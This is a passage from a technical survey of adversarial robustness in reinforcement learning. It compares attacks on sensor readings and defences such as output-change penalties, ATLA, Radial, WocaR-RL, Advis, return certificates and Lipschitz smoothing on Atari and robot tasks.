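Choosing among a few moves is nearly the same problem as choosing among a few labels. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the return that would follow each possible move, $Q(s,a)$, and plays the move with the highest estimate, $a^*(s)$. A small input error either changes the move or has no effect on the game. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the distance between actions with a hinge penalty:

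$$\sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat s \in B(s)}\;\max_{a \ne a^*(s)}\big[Q(\hat s,a) - Q(\hat s,a^*(s))\big],\; -c\Big\}.$$

Suppose the network estimates 5.0 for "left" and 4.6 for "right" on the clean image, so it plays "left". The search finds an altered image where the estimates are 4.7 and 4.9, so the penalty is their difference, 0.2. Training then raises "left" relative to "right" on that image. Once "left" leads by at least $c$, a small positive number, on every altered image, the penalty stays at $-c$ and no longer affects the weights. The estimates may still change a great deal between images, as long as "left" keeps that lead. The torque penalty has no such threshold, so it keeps changing the weights until the output doesn't respond to the altered input at all.

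The penalty uses the network's own choice $a^*(s)$ in place of a correct label, so it can train the policy to keep choosing a bad action when the input is perturbed. Zhang and colleagues trained without the penalty for the first 1.5 million of 6 million frames, then gradually increased the perturbation radius.

The policies were tested on Atari games with changes of at most 1/255 per pixel, which is one brightness step. Each cell in the table gives the average score without an attack, then the average score under a ten-step gradient attack.

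| Game | Ordinary DQN | DQN with half its training frames attacked | Hinge penalty, gradient search | Hinge penalty, convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 → −21 | 10 → −21 | 21 → 21 | 21 → 21 |
| Freeway | 34 → 0 | 25 → 0 | 34 → 24 | 30 → 30 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 → 56 | 1,126 → 9 | 1,245 → 1,006 | 1,235 → 1,232 |

On a fourth game, RoadRunner, the policy trained on attacked frames scored 22,944 without the attack and 14 with it. The policy trained with the convex penalty scored about 44,700 in both cases. Only 47.5% of its moves were certified, so the relaxation was too loose to certify many moves that the attack could not exploit.

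Training on attacked frames gave no protection in these games, even though choosing from a fixed list of moves closely resembles classification. The fixed list evidently doesn't solve the problem with the data. A method by Fischer and colleagues supports the same explanation. They trained a second network to reproduce a trained player's moves, using a certified defence for classifiers. This is closer to ordinary classification because the trained player supplies the right answers, and on Pong the second network kept a score of 18 out of 21 under a four-step attack. But on BankHeist it scored only 239 without an attack, less than a fifth of the ordinary score.

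### Robots that classify what they see

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues tested adversarial training on a real four-wheeled robot that follows a person. One network recognises three gestures in camera images. Two of the gestures switch the robot on and off, and the third does nothing. Another network takes 541 distances from a laser scanner and chooses one of seven commands, such as "stay" or "left forward".

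They trained the gesture network against pixel changes of up to one or two brightness steps. For the laser network they used a generalisation they call safety-domain training, in which the designer specifies a region of inputs, rather than a small ball around each example, and the commands allowed there. Here, the network must not produce a forward command for any scan that shows an object within 20 centimetres ahead. Each level from 1 to 3 applies this rule to more scans than the one before, and interval bounds guarantee that the network satisfies it. The team then drove the robot through seven test scenarios with each network.

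| Network | Training | Accuracy on validation examples | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures | Ordinary | 98.4% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures | Radius 1 | 92.8% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures | Radius 2 | 71.9% | 18 misread gestures |
| Laser | Ordinary | 84.7% | 7 of 7 scenarios completed |
| Laser | Safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Laser | Safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
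| Laser | Safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The ordinary laser network drove best, but an attack could make it command "forward" with a large object 10 centimetres away. The safer networks resisted that attack but failed at ordinary driving. At levels 1 and 2, they failed only while moving forward, close to the edge of the region where the rule applies. Both networks failed in the narrow hallway, possibly because nearby walls produce scans that resemble an obstacle.

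Lechner and colleagues also argue theoretically that errors will gather outside the protected regions. Their argument assumes that any training example inside a region has a command that the region allows. A label rule can satisfy this assumption, but continuous torques with a ball around each example usually can't, because neighbouring examples inside the ball have slightly different torques. The theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to the output-change penalty.

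The gesture results may also be due more to the training setup than to adversarial training itself. The team retrained only the last few layers of an existing network on 1,825 images, although robust classifiers need more capacity than ordinary ones. At a radius of 2, the network labelled only 32.5% of the attacked training images correctly, so it failed to fit its own training data.

In the 2022 follow-up, Lechner and colleagues tested whether newer techniques would help. They trained 456 models on three tasks, using larger networks, vision transformers (which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another), smoother activation functions, tuned training settings, and a method that also disturbs the weights during training. They concluded that the accuracy lost still outweighs the robustness gained by an order of magnitude.

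The laser task supports this conclusion best. Making the network sixteen times as large raised accuracy at safety level 2 by about 2 percentage points. At the larger size, safety training lowered accuracy by 7 points at levels 1 and 2 and by 31 points at level 3.

On the gesture task, adversarial training made the largest vision transformer more robust without lowering its accuracy. Trained at a radius of 8 with disturbed weights, the network correctly labelled 88.9% of newly collected images and 89.7% of the validation images under attack. With ordinary training, it reached 85.9% and 20.8%. The best ordinary network of any kind was still about 5 points more accurate, at 94.1%. The attack was a short gradient search, so a stronger one might lower the 89.7%.

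In the third task, a network predicted the curvature of the road from a car's camera and steered in a simulator. Most ordinary models completed all 200 runs in summer and winter without leaving the road. At the largest training radii no model drove safely, and none of the adversarially trained models could handle autumn or night scenes, which were not in the training data. All of these runs used unaltered images, so the crash counts measure how much adversarial training worsened normal driving, but not how much it helped against altered images.

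### How far does smoothness answer the objection?

Zhao and colleagues replied that the 2021 paper studied "fundamentally different problems". Its networks are classifiers, whose correct output jumps from one label to another. A torque policy approximates a movement that obeys smooth equations, so it can be both steady and accurate.

The reply fits the 2021 experiments well, because both networks chose from a short list of commands. When a robot is slightly closer to an obstacle, the right command can change from "forward" to "stay", so a network that gives the same command over a wide region of scans must be wrong somewhere near that change. An arm moving through free space has no point where the right command switches like this.

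The road-curvature network outputs a continuous number, so the reply does not cover it. A change of a few brightness steps also leaves the true curvature unchanged, but this smoothness in the right answer did not prevent the loss of driving performance. The number of inputs may matter more. Each image has 23,040 values, compared with nine for Zhao and colleagues' simplest arm. The larger driving networks also withstood adversarial training better than the smallest one.

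Zhao and colleagues exclude physical contact, so their reply provides little evidence about walking or grasping. The penalised PPO walkers, which touch the ground at almost every step, show that the penalty can work without smooth physics. But those policies had at most 376 inputs, all of them joint and body measurements.

Neither of Lechner and colleagues' papers tested the output-change penalty. Both used losses that compare the output for an altered input with a given label or target. Repeating the driving task with the penalty, and testing the car on both clean and altered images, would show whether the training method or the camera input causes the drop in driving performance.

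## Is the input error that changes the action most also the most harmful?

The input error that changes the action most is usually not the most harmful. In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 tests, an ordinary PPO policy for the two-legged Walker2d earned a return of 4,620 without an attack and 4,469 when the attacker searched at every step for the reading that changed the action most. That attack did no more damage than random noise. An attack that searched for readings with low estimated future reward cut the return to 914.

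The output-change penalty can still protect a policy against such attacks, because no allowed error can move the action further than the largest change the penalty measures. But it also reduces harmless changes in the action. Several newer training methods try to measure harm directly, and most of them work better when combined with the penalty.

### Why the size of a change says little about harm

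The input error that changes the action most may not be the most harmful, partly because harm depends on how errors add up over time. The falling robot from the section on theory is an example. Without correction, its deviation grows by 20% per step, and the policy corrects it with a gain of 0.3. A sensor error of size $\epsilon$ changes the action by $0.3\epsilon$ whether it is positive or negative, so both signs do equally well in a search for the largest change. If the sign is random at each step, the robot's typical deviation is $0.69\epsilon$. If the sign stays the same, the deviation reaches $3\epsilon$, even though each action change is the same size.

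Errors in some motor commands also lower the return more than errors in others. For the linear policy with gains 3 and 1, suppose that each unit of error in the first command lowers the return by 1 point, while each unit in the second lowers it by 20. With a radius of 0.1, the largest action change comes from an error in the first input, which changes the first command by 0.3 and lowers the return by 0.3 points. An error of the same size in the second input changes the second command by only 0.1 but lowers the return by 2 points.

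### Attacking the estimated return

The attack that cut the walker's return to 914 is called robust Sarsa. The attacker first trains a critic $Q(s,a)$ to estimate the return that will follow if the finished policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The training data are recorded sequences of state, action, reward, next state and next action, whose initials give Sarsa its name. At each step of the attack, a gradient search then looks for

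$$\min_{\hat s \in B(s)} Q\big(s, \pi(\hat s)\big).$$

The true state $s$ stays fixed, and only the action depends on the false reading $\hat s$.

The attacker's critic is trained only on actions that the policy takes, so its estimates for other actions may be wrong, and the search would exploit those mistakes instead of the policy's. Robust Sarsa therefore adds an output-change penalty to the critic's training, which applies when a small change in the action changes the critic's estimate.

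### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained the attacker with PPO. This is possible because finding the worst adversary for a fixed policy is an ordinary Markov decision process. At each step:

1. The attacker's network receives the true state and outputs an error for each input.
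2. The computer clips the altered reading back into the perturbation set.
3. The robot's policy acts on the altered reading, and the robot moves from its true state.
4. The attacker receives the negative of the robot's reward.

PPO evaluates each input error by everything that happens afterwards, so the attacker can learn to set up a fall many steps ahead. The attacker doesn't need the policy's weights, but it has to run the policy for a very long time. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes.

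| Robot (radius) | Training | No attack | Largest action change | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | Ordinary PPO | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Hopper (0.075) | With penalty | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | Ordinary PPO | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | With penalty | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 |
| Ant (0.15) | Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
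| Ant (0.15) | With penalty | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | Ordinary PPO | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | With penalty | 3,632 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

The learned attacker did the most damage in every row. It made the ordinary Ant and HalfCheetah run backwards, which is why their returns are negative. The comparison somewhat favours the two strongest attacks because the researchers tried many settings of each and reported the most damaging one.

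The search for the largest action change lowered the ordinary walker's return by 36% here, compared with 3% in 2020 at the same radius. The two walkers came from different training runs, so the 2020 result shows that this attack can fail badly, but not that it usually does. On the penalised walker, the attack did slightly more damage than robust Sarsa.

The penalty gave the walker some protection against a learned attacker, even though the penalty does not model that attacker. The attacker reduced the ordinary walker's return by 76% and the penalised walker's by 35%.

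An attacker is harder to train when the robot has many sensors, because it must choose an error for every input. PA-AD, a 2022 attack by Sun and colleagues, instead trains a network to choose a bad action, then uses a gradient search to look for the reading that brings the policy's output closest to that action. For Ant, the network outputs 8 motor commands instead of 111 input errors.

### A weakness that smoothing cannot remove

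Zhang and colleagues also attacked an agent that had no neural network. The agent moved around a small grid towards a target, avoiding traps, and followed an exact table of the best move for every cell. The attacker could tell the agent it was in any neighbouring cell instead of the true one. This was enough to send the agent into a trap repeatedly.

The table was steep because neighbouring cells sometimes need different moves, and a policy that gave them the same move would also fail. A policy with eight internal memory states earned almost the full reward, but it was computed for this one attacker, and a different attacker might still defeat it. The example does show that comparing a reading with earlier ones can expose an error that no single reading reveals.

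### Training against a learned attacker

In alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), the same researchers trained the robot and its attacker in turns. The attacker stays fixed while the policy practises on altered readings, then the policy stays fixed while the attacker improves. Earlier methods had trained robots against weaker attacks based on a critic, which gave little protection. In the 2021 tests, a walker trained against critic-based attacks earned a reward of 4,058 without an attack but 733 under the strongest one, less than the ordinary walker's 1,086.

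Zhang and colleagues tested ATLA with an ordinary network and with an LSTM, a network that carries memory from one step to the next. They trained 21 policies for each setup and reported the one with the median return under attack. The table gives returns under the strongest of six attack types.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Penalty alone | ATLA, no memory | ATLA, LSTM | ATLA, LSTM and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
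| Hopper | 636 | 1,076 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 2,908 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| Ant | −872 | 2,511 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | 3,028 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |

Without memory, ATLA did worse than the penalty on all four robots. (According to the paper's text, it did better on Hopper and Walker2d, but the paper's own numbers contradict this.) With memory (an LSTM), ATLA did better than the penalty on two robots. Combining ATLA, memory and the penalty gave the best result on every robot, but nobody tested an LSTM with the penalty and no attacker, so we can't tell how much the attacker contributed.

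On Hopper, strengthening the penalty did not work as well as training against an attacker. At every weight the researchers tried, the return under attack stayed below that of the best ATLA policies. At the largest weight, the return without an attack fell to 1,436.

### Radial: the ordinary loss under a pessimistic policy

Training a second network takes many extra robot steps, so other methods estimate the harm from data that PPO has already collected. Radial (Oikarinen et al., 2021) uses convex relaxation to bound the mean of the policy's normal distribution over actions across all allowed readings. For each recorded action, it then assumes the least favourable mean within those bounds. This is the mean that makes the action least likely if it turned out better than average, and most likely if it turned out worse.

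The result is a pessimistic action probability, $\pi^{wc}(a \mid s)$. Dividing it by the action's old probability gives a ratio $\rho^{wc}$, which replaces the usual ratio in PPO's loss:

$$-\min\big(\rho^{wc} A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho^{wc}, 1-c, 1+c)\,A\big).$$

Suppose the robot draws its action from a normal curve centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and an input error can move the center anywhere between $-0.1$ and 0.1. The robot draws the action 0.2. If that action has an advantage of 1, Radial uses a center of $-0.1$, which makes the action 0.54 times as likely and raises the loss from $-1$ to $-0.54$. If the advantage is $-1$, Radial uses a center of 0.1, which makes the action 1.45 times as likely and raises the loss from 1 to 1.45. Training can lower either loss by narrowing the range in which an input error can move the center.

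The advantage makes Radial more selective than the output-change penalty. Where every action is about equally good, the advantages are near zero, so Radial applies almost no penalty however far an input error moves the action. Its weakness is that the advantage assumes the attack lasts for a single step, after which the robot acts normally. Radial's pessimism is also slightly inconsistent, because no single false reading could put the middle at both $-0.1$ and 0.1.

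Radial did well on one of three robots in a 2026 retest. HalfCheetah lost less than 1% of its return under the strongest attacker, but Hopper lost 75% and Walker2d 83%. Andam and colleagues, who ran the retest, used the loss function from the Radial paper, which differs from the one in Radial's released code, so the released code may give different results.

### WocaR-RL: a critic that expects the worst

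Liang and colleagues published WocaR-RL in 2022. It trains an extra critic, $Q_{wc}$, to estimate the return under a lasting attack. For a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the critic's target is

$$r + \gamma \min_{\hat a \in \mathcal{A}(s')} Q_{wc}(s', \hat a),$$

where $\mathcal{A}(s')$ contains every action that a false reading could cause in $s'$. Convex relaxation supplies the limits of this set, and a 50-step gradient search finds the minimum. Suppose that the reward is 5, that the policy's normal next action is worth 300, and that the worst action an attacker could cause is worth 200. With a discount of 0.99, the target is 203, whereas an ordinary critic's would be 302. Repeated over many steps, this carries the expected damage backwards in time without a single attacked episode.

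The policy's update then favours actions with a high $Q_{wc}$. As published, WocaR-RL also includes an output-change penalty, weighted by the difference between a state's normal value and the value of the worst action there. States where a wrong action would be disastrous therefore get more smoothing. Andam and colleagues found that the released code leaves this weighting out. The code also computes the attacker's possible actions for a radius of 0.01 on every robot, although the attacks in their tests used radii of 0.05 to 0.15.

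A 2026 comparison tested the critic without the penalty. The critic alone gave almost no protection on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where adding the penalty back raised the worst return by more than 4,000 points.

The update rule suggests why the critic is not enough on its own. $Q_{wc}$ is a fixed number while the policy trains, so the update changes only which actions the policy prefers at correct readings. This can steer the robot towards states where attacks do little harm, but it does not make the policy respond less to a false reading.

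### Three penalties as bounds on one gap

In their paper on the shared theory of these methods, Andam and colleagues derive a bound for each penalty on the gap $G$ between a policy's return with correct readings and its return under the worst attack. They start from a 2017 theorem by Achiam and colleagues that compares the returns of any two policies and holds for any function $f$ of the state. Andam and colleagues take the attacked policy as one of the two and make three choices of $f$.

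Setting $f$ to zero gives the corrected version of the 2020 bound. With $D$ the average total variation between the normal and attacked action distributions, it is

$$G \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D.$$

Setting $f$ to the policy's normal value function gives a bound that contains Radial's objective:

$$G \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^{wc}}\big[A(s,a)\big] + \frac{2\gamma \max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D.$$

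Setting it to the negative of the value under attack gives one that contains WocaR-RL's, where $A_{wc}$ is the advantage when the robot is under attack:

$$G \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A_{wc}(s,a)\big] + \frac{4R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D.$$

All three averages are over the states the robot visits without an attack. Each bound contains $D$, which the output-change penalty reduces. Andam and colleagues conclude that this explains why adding the penalty to Radial or WocaR-RL makes policies more robust.

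The explanation is convincing for Radial. The first term would be the exact loss of return if the attack changed the robot's actions but not the states it visits. An attack also pushes the robot into other states, and the $D$ term limits the harm from that. Radial by itself ignores this harm.

However, the bound is a poor guide to balancing the two terms. The first term is at most $2\max|A|\,D/(1-\gamma)$. At a discount factor of 0.99, this maximum is about 1% of the second term, so a method that weighted the terms as the bound does would train almost entirely on the penalty.

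The bound shows that $D$ limits the gap $G$, but it does not show that WocaR-RL's critic helps. By a standard identity, the average of $A_{wc}$ in the first term, divided by $1-\gamma$, exactly equals $G$. The bound therefore reads $G \le -G + 2B$, where $B$ is the right-hand side of the plain bound, and this simplifies to the plain bound, $G \le B$. Andam and colleagues use the same rearrangement in one of their proofs. The lack of support for the critic fits the experiments, in which the critic alone gave almost no protection.

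### Tuning the weight during training

The same paper turns the penalty's weight into something that training can adjust. It states the goal as a constrained problem, which is to maximise the return with correct readings while keeping the gap below a tolerated loss $\Delta$. Since the gap itself is unknown, one of the bounds, $C(\pi)$, takes its place. The usual way to solve such a problem is

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J(\pi) - \lambda\big(C(\pi) - \Delta\big).$$

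Here $J$ is the return and $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, a price on each unit by which the policy breaks the constraint. After every batch of robot steps, the computer sets

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \nu\,(C(\pi) - \Delta)\big),$$

with a small learning rate $\nu$. The price rises while the bound exceeds the tolerated loss and falls otherwise. Ordinary training with the penalty is the same problem with $\lambda$ held fixed.

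Andam and colleagues set $\Delta$ to a fraction of the current return, usually 20%. They replace the largest possible reward and advantage with the largest ones in the latest batch. They leave out the terms for how much the policy has changed since the batch was collected, because PPO's clip already limits that change.

As explained in the section on reinforcement learning, the plain bound is so loose that $\lambda$ may rarely fall. For example, the certified KL divergence of the 2020 hopper gives a bound of about 4,900 when $R_{\max} = 1$. Even at the slowest learning rate tested, $\lambda$ would reach the highest ceiling tested, 1, after about 20 of the hundreds of updates in a training run.

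They tested three versions. The first uses the plain bound, and its results appear in the section on reinforcement learning. The second uses the Radial bound. The third drops the tolerated loss and instead requires that the return under attack never falls from one update to the next. The table gives the return without an attack, then under the strongest of 2,328 attackers. It also includes ATLA, an ATLA variant that trains against PA-AD, and a method called Advis, all from the companion paper.

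| Training method (2026 runs) | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radial bound, adjusted weight | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |
| No fall between updates, adjusted weight | 5,335 → 4,670 | 2,782 → 1,157 | 4,434 → 1,603 |
| ATLA | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| ATLA with PA-AD | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

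The version of Radial with an adjusted weight had the highest worst-case return on Walker2d of any method in the two papers. Radial combined with the penalty at a fixed weight reached 3,977 there. On HalfCheetah, the fixed-weight combination reached 4,614, and adjusting the weight lowered the return.

The tolerated loss matters a great deal on some robots. Under robust Sarsa attacks, the adjusted Radial policy for HalfCheetah scored 888 with a tolerated loss of 10%, 4,680 with 20% and 3,769 with 50%. The method is meant to spare engineers the search for a good weight, but they still have to search for a good tolerated loss.

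ATLA had no memory or penalty in these runs, and its walker scored 222 under attack, compared with 2,213 in 2021. Part of the difference may come from the much larger set of attackers in 2026. Training against PA-AD took about 4.6 hours on HalfCheetah, twice as long as training with the penalty.

### Reusing normal episodes to imagine attacked ones

Advis is short for adversarial importance sampling. Importance sampling estimates how one policy would do from episodes that another policy recorded, by giving more weight to the episodes that the first policy would have been more likely to produce. Andam and colleagues apply it to the pessimistic policy from Radial. With $N$ recorded episodes of return $R(\tau_i)$, the estimated return under attack is

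$$\hat J(\pi^{wc}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\prod_{t}\frac{\pi^{wc}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{old}(a_t \mid s_t)}\right] R(\tau_i).$$

Training then adds a loss based on this estimate. One version maximises the estimate, another penalises its squared difference from the normal return, and a third penalises the difference only when the attacked return is lower. No version was best on every robot. The method needs no extra robot steps or networks. Because the ratios multiply along an episode, it can account for errors that build up.

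Multiplying the ratios also makes the estimate unstable. With the ratios from the Radial example, an episode of ten good actions gets a weight of 0.002 and an episode of ten bad ones gets a weight of 43, so a few episodes would dominate the average. Andam and colleagues raise the radius gradually, cap or normalise the weights, and use short windows instead of whole episodes. Short windows steady the estimate but limit how far ahead it can account for an attack's effects.

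The paper reports that Advis had the highest worst-case return on all three robots, but this holds only against methods without an added penalty. In the companion paper, the penalty with an adjusted weight did much better than Advis on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, though Advis remains the best on Hopper.

Advis also outperformed the penalty and Radial under robust Sarsa attacks when the team replaced PPO with A3C, another learning algorithm. Its lead was large on Walker2d (2,170 against 1,726 for Radial and 714 for the penalty) but negligible on Hopper (996 against 955 for Radial and 992 for the penalty). Advis also trained faster than the penalty, taking 1.7 hours on HalfCheetah at a similar batch size.

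### Guaranteeing a minimum return

If an attack lowers a walker's return to 401, the walker's worst-case return is at most 401. A failed attack doesn't show that a policy is robust, because a better attacker may exist. Andam and colleagues tried up to 56 random settings for the robust Sarsa attack and never found an attacker as damaging as the best one from a full grid of settings. A certificate gives a lower bound on the policy's return under any allowed attack.

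Convex relaxation can limit the change in a single action, but following those limits through the robot's physics is much harder. Recent return certificates avoid the problem with randomised smoothing. Before each action, the computer adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the reading, and the policy acts on the noisy result. An attacker can only shift the centre of the noise. If the shifts over a whole episode have a combined Euclidean length of at most $\epsilon$, the total variation between normal and attacked episodes is at most

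$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

The formula is the same as the earlier one for Gaussian actions, but the noise now enters before the network. No network, however steep, can make two nearly identical distributions of readings easier to tell apart, so the guarantee needs no output-change penalty.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 200, the noisy policy averages 180, and $\sigma$ is 0.05. The average return can fall by at most the total variation times the range of returns.

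| Total error over the episode | Total variation | Guaranteed average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 164 |
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 103 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 43 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0 |

The certificate's limit on total error covers the entire episode, whereas the attacks on Walker2d could change each of its 17 inputs by 0.05 at every step. Over 1,000 steps, those errors have a combined length (L2 norm) of about 6.5. This kind of certificate would guarantee nothing against them unless the noise were far larger, and a walker could not act usefully on readings that noisy.

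Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend these certificates to designers who care about bad episodes as well as the average. Their measure is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big], \qquad \beta < 0,$$

which is roughly the average return minus a charge for its variance. With $\beta = -0.01$, a policy that always earns 100 scores 100, while one that earns 0 or 200 with equal chance scores only 57.

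The guarantee is computed for an imaginary attacker, stronger than the real one, that can change the probabilities of whole episodes as long as their distribution stays within a set distance of the normal one. Finding the worst case is then a convex optimization problem with two unknowns, which can be solved from sampled episodes. A margin for sampling error makes the result hold with 99% confidence.

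The derivation assumes that the attacker spends its whole budget on the first reading. Kumar and colleagues proved earlier that this assumption is safe when the budget limits the Euclidean length of the errors. Li and colleagues also state their method for other norms, and for some of these the assumption is unsafe. For example, if the budget limits the sum of the errors' fourth powers, an attacker can get a larger Euclidean length from the same budget by spreading the error over many steps.

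Li and colleagues tested their certificates on a simulated lunar lander, a pole-balancing cart and a machine-replacement problem, using both Euclidean budgets and budgets on the sum of absolute errors. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher guaranteed returns than policies trained only for average return, especially at larger budgets. This held even when the certificate measured only the average. A likely reason is that the hypothetical attacker lowers returns by making bad episodes more common, and a cautious policy has fewer of them.

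The guaranteed return first rose as policies became more risk-averse and then fell, because the returns of very risk-averse policies were too low even without an attack. The lander and the cart accept only a short list of commands, so the results do not yet extend to robots that output continuous torques.

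## When does a steadier policy perform worse, and are there cheaper ways to get one?

A steadier policy performs worse when the right action changes abruptly, or when the penalty is so strong that the robot reacts too weakly. Several other methods also make a policy steadier, often with fewer resources. Researchers have run most of them on physical robots, whereas the experiments with the worst-case penalty in earlier sections all used simulators. But there is little evidence on how well these other methods handle deliberately chosen sensor errors.

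### Where the right action jumps

Suppose a robot drives towards a pole that blocks everything within 0.5 m of its centre. The robot measures its sideways offset $x$ from that centre, between −1 and 1 m, takes one sideways step of $u$ metres and then drives straight ahead. In the training examples, the robot always steps 1 m away from the pole, so $u$ is 1 when $x$ is positive and −1 when $x$ is negative. The robot clears the pole in every example.

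The right action jumps at $x = 0$, and the output-change penalty makes the jump expensive. Suppose the trained policy instead rises in a straight line from −1 to 1 as the offset goes from $-w$ to $w$. If the offsets are spread evenly and $w$ is at least $\epsilon$, the average loss is

$$\frac{w}{3} + \lambda\left(\frac{\epsilon^2}{w} + \frac{\epsilon^3}{3w^2}\right).$$

The first term is the imitation error and the second is the penalty. With a weight of 1, the total is smallest at $w = 2\epsilon$. Near the pole's centre, the policy then averages left and right, so its step is too short.

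| Radius $\epsilon$ | Policy averages within | Robot hits the pole if it starts within |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 0.10 m of the centre | 4.5 cm of the centre |
| 0.1 m | 0.20 m | 8.3 cm |
| 0.2 m | 0.40 m | 14.3 cm |

The jump was harmless in this example. If an unpenalised robot is 5 cm to the right of centre and a wrong reading makes it step left, it ends up 0.95 m to the left of centre and still clears the pole.

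Reading the offset more often reduces the damage. If the robot reads its offset ten times on the way and each time moves a tenth of the commanded step, a small offset grows by half at each reading. With a radius of 0.1 m, the penalised robot then hits the pole only if it starts within 1.2 cm of the centre. Deliberate sensor errors of up to 0.1 m can hold either robot in front of the pole by making its offset appear to be on the wrong side whenever it drifts. A policy with memory could avoid this by choosing a side at the first reading and keeping to it.

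The averaging happens because the policy outputs a single action. A policy that can give probability to two separate actions, such as a diffusion policy, could choose left or right at random near the centre. Its action distribution would then be the same on both sides of the centre line, so it would clear the pole without a large penalty.

An emergency stop also requires a jump, but averaging does less harm there because half speed is a reasonable compromise between driving and stopping, unlike driving straight ahead when the choice is between left and right. Suppose the robot should drive at 1 metre per second until an obstacle is 0.5 m away, then stop. With a radius of 0.1 m, the same calculation gives a robot that starts to slow at 0.7 m and stops completely at 0.3 m. Its designer can compensate by making the examples stop earlier.

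A gripper should close gently until its fingers touch an object, then squeeze. If its only input is the distance to the object, a penalty with a radius of 1 cm makes it start squeezing about 2 cm too early. A touch sensor that reads 0 or 1 avoids this, because a small radius around one reading doesn't include the other. A limit on the network's slope everywhere would still restrict the jump, since a network with Lipschitz constant $K$ can change its output by at most $K$ between the two readings.

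Contact also makes the robot's state jump. In *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that impacts often break the assumption of smooth physics, so they smooth only near the visited states.

### When smoothing makes a robot sluggish

Even where the right action changes gradually, a strong penalty can weaken the response too much. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) varied the weight of a penalty on the policy's slopes in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*. The table gives averages over three training runs of a simulated humanoid. Action jitter measures how abruptly the commands change over time.

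| Penalty weight | Return for following speed commands | Action jitter | Average joint speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.9 | 42.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.001 | 26.3 | 3.7 | 11.4 |
| 0.002 | 26.0 | 3.2 | 10.7 |
| 0.005 | 23.9 | 2.1 | 10.4 |
| 0.01 | 16.1 | 0.17 | 2.8 |

The smallest weight removed over 90% of the jitter and reduced the return by 9%. At the largest weight, the joints moved at about a fifth of their original speed, so the robot probably barely walked. It may still have earned some of the return because many commanded speeds were close to zero. Jitter kept falling as the weight rose, so a developer who judged policies by smoothness alone would have chosen the one that walked worst.

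Some parts of a robot also need quicker reactions than others. Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, argue that legs must absorb shocks from uneven ground while the arms and head stay steady. They limit acceleration to 600 radians per second squared in leg joints and 20 in arm joints. Once a joint reaches 70% of its limit during training, the episode may end early, and the robot then loses its future rewards. The chance of this rises as the joint gets closer to the limit. These limits apply to the robot's movement, so they do not bound its response to a sensor error that never occurred in training.

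### Varying the limit from state to state

A radius that depends on the state could smooth the policy where that is harmless and leave it responsive elsewhere. L2C2 (Kobayashi, 2022) penalizes the difference between the policy's output at a state and its output at a random point between that state and the next one, so the two points can be farther apart when the robot is moving fast. It applies the same kind of penalty to the critic.

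One weakness of this rule is that a foot's velocity jumps when it hits the ground, so the two states are far apart just when the right action may need to change abruptly. Still, in the largest comparison of smoothing methods among the sources here, described below, L2C2 did not lower the average return by more than about 5% on any of eight tasks.

He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, derive the limit on the policy's slopes from how stiffly the engineer allows the robot to resist being pushed in each direction. The limit depends on the state, and the penalty is zero below it. They report steadier walking, better resistance to impacts and lower energy use on humanoid robots. *Robust Locomotion Policy with Adaptive Lipschitz Constraint for Legged Robots* instead trains a second network to choose the limit, trading performance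 against robustness.

These methods make the limit more flexible, but a limit that allows a sharp response also lets sensor errors through.

### Penalising slopes at the visited states

The gradient penalty of Chen, He and colleagues doesn't search for an error. It adds to the PPO loss the average of

$$\|\nabla_s \log \pi(a \mid s)\|^2,$$

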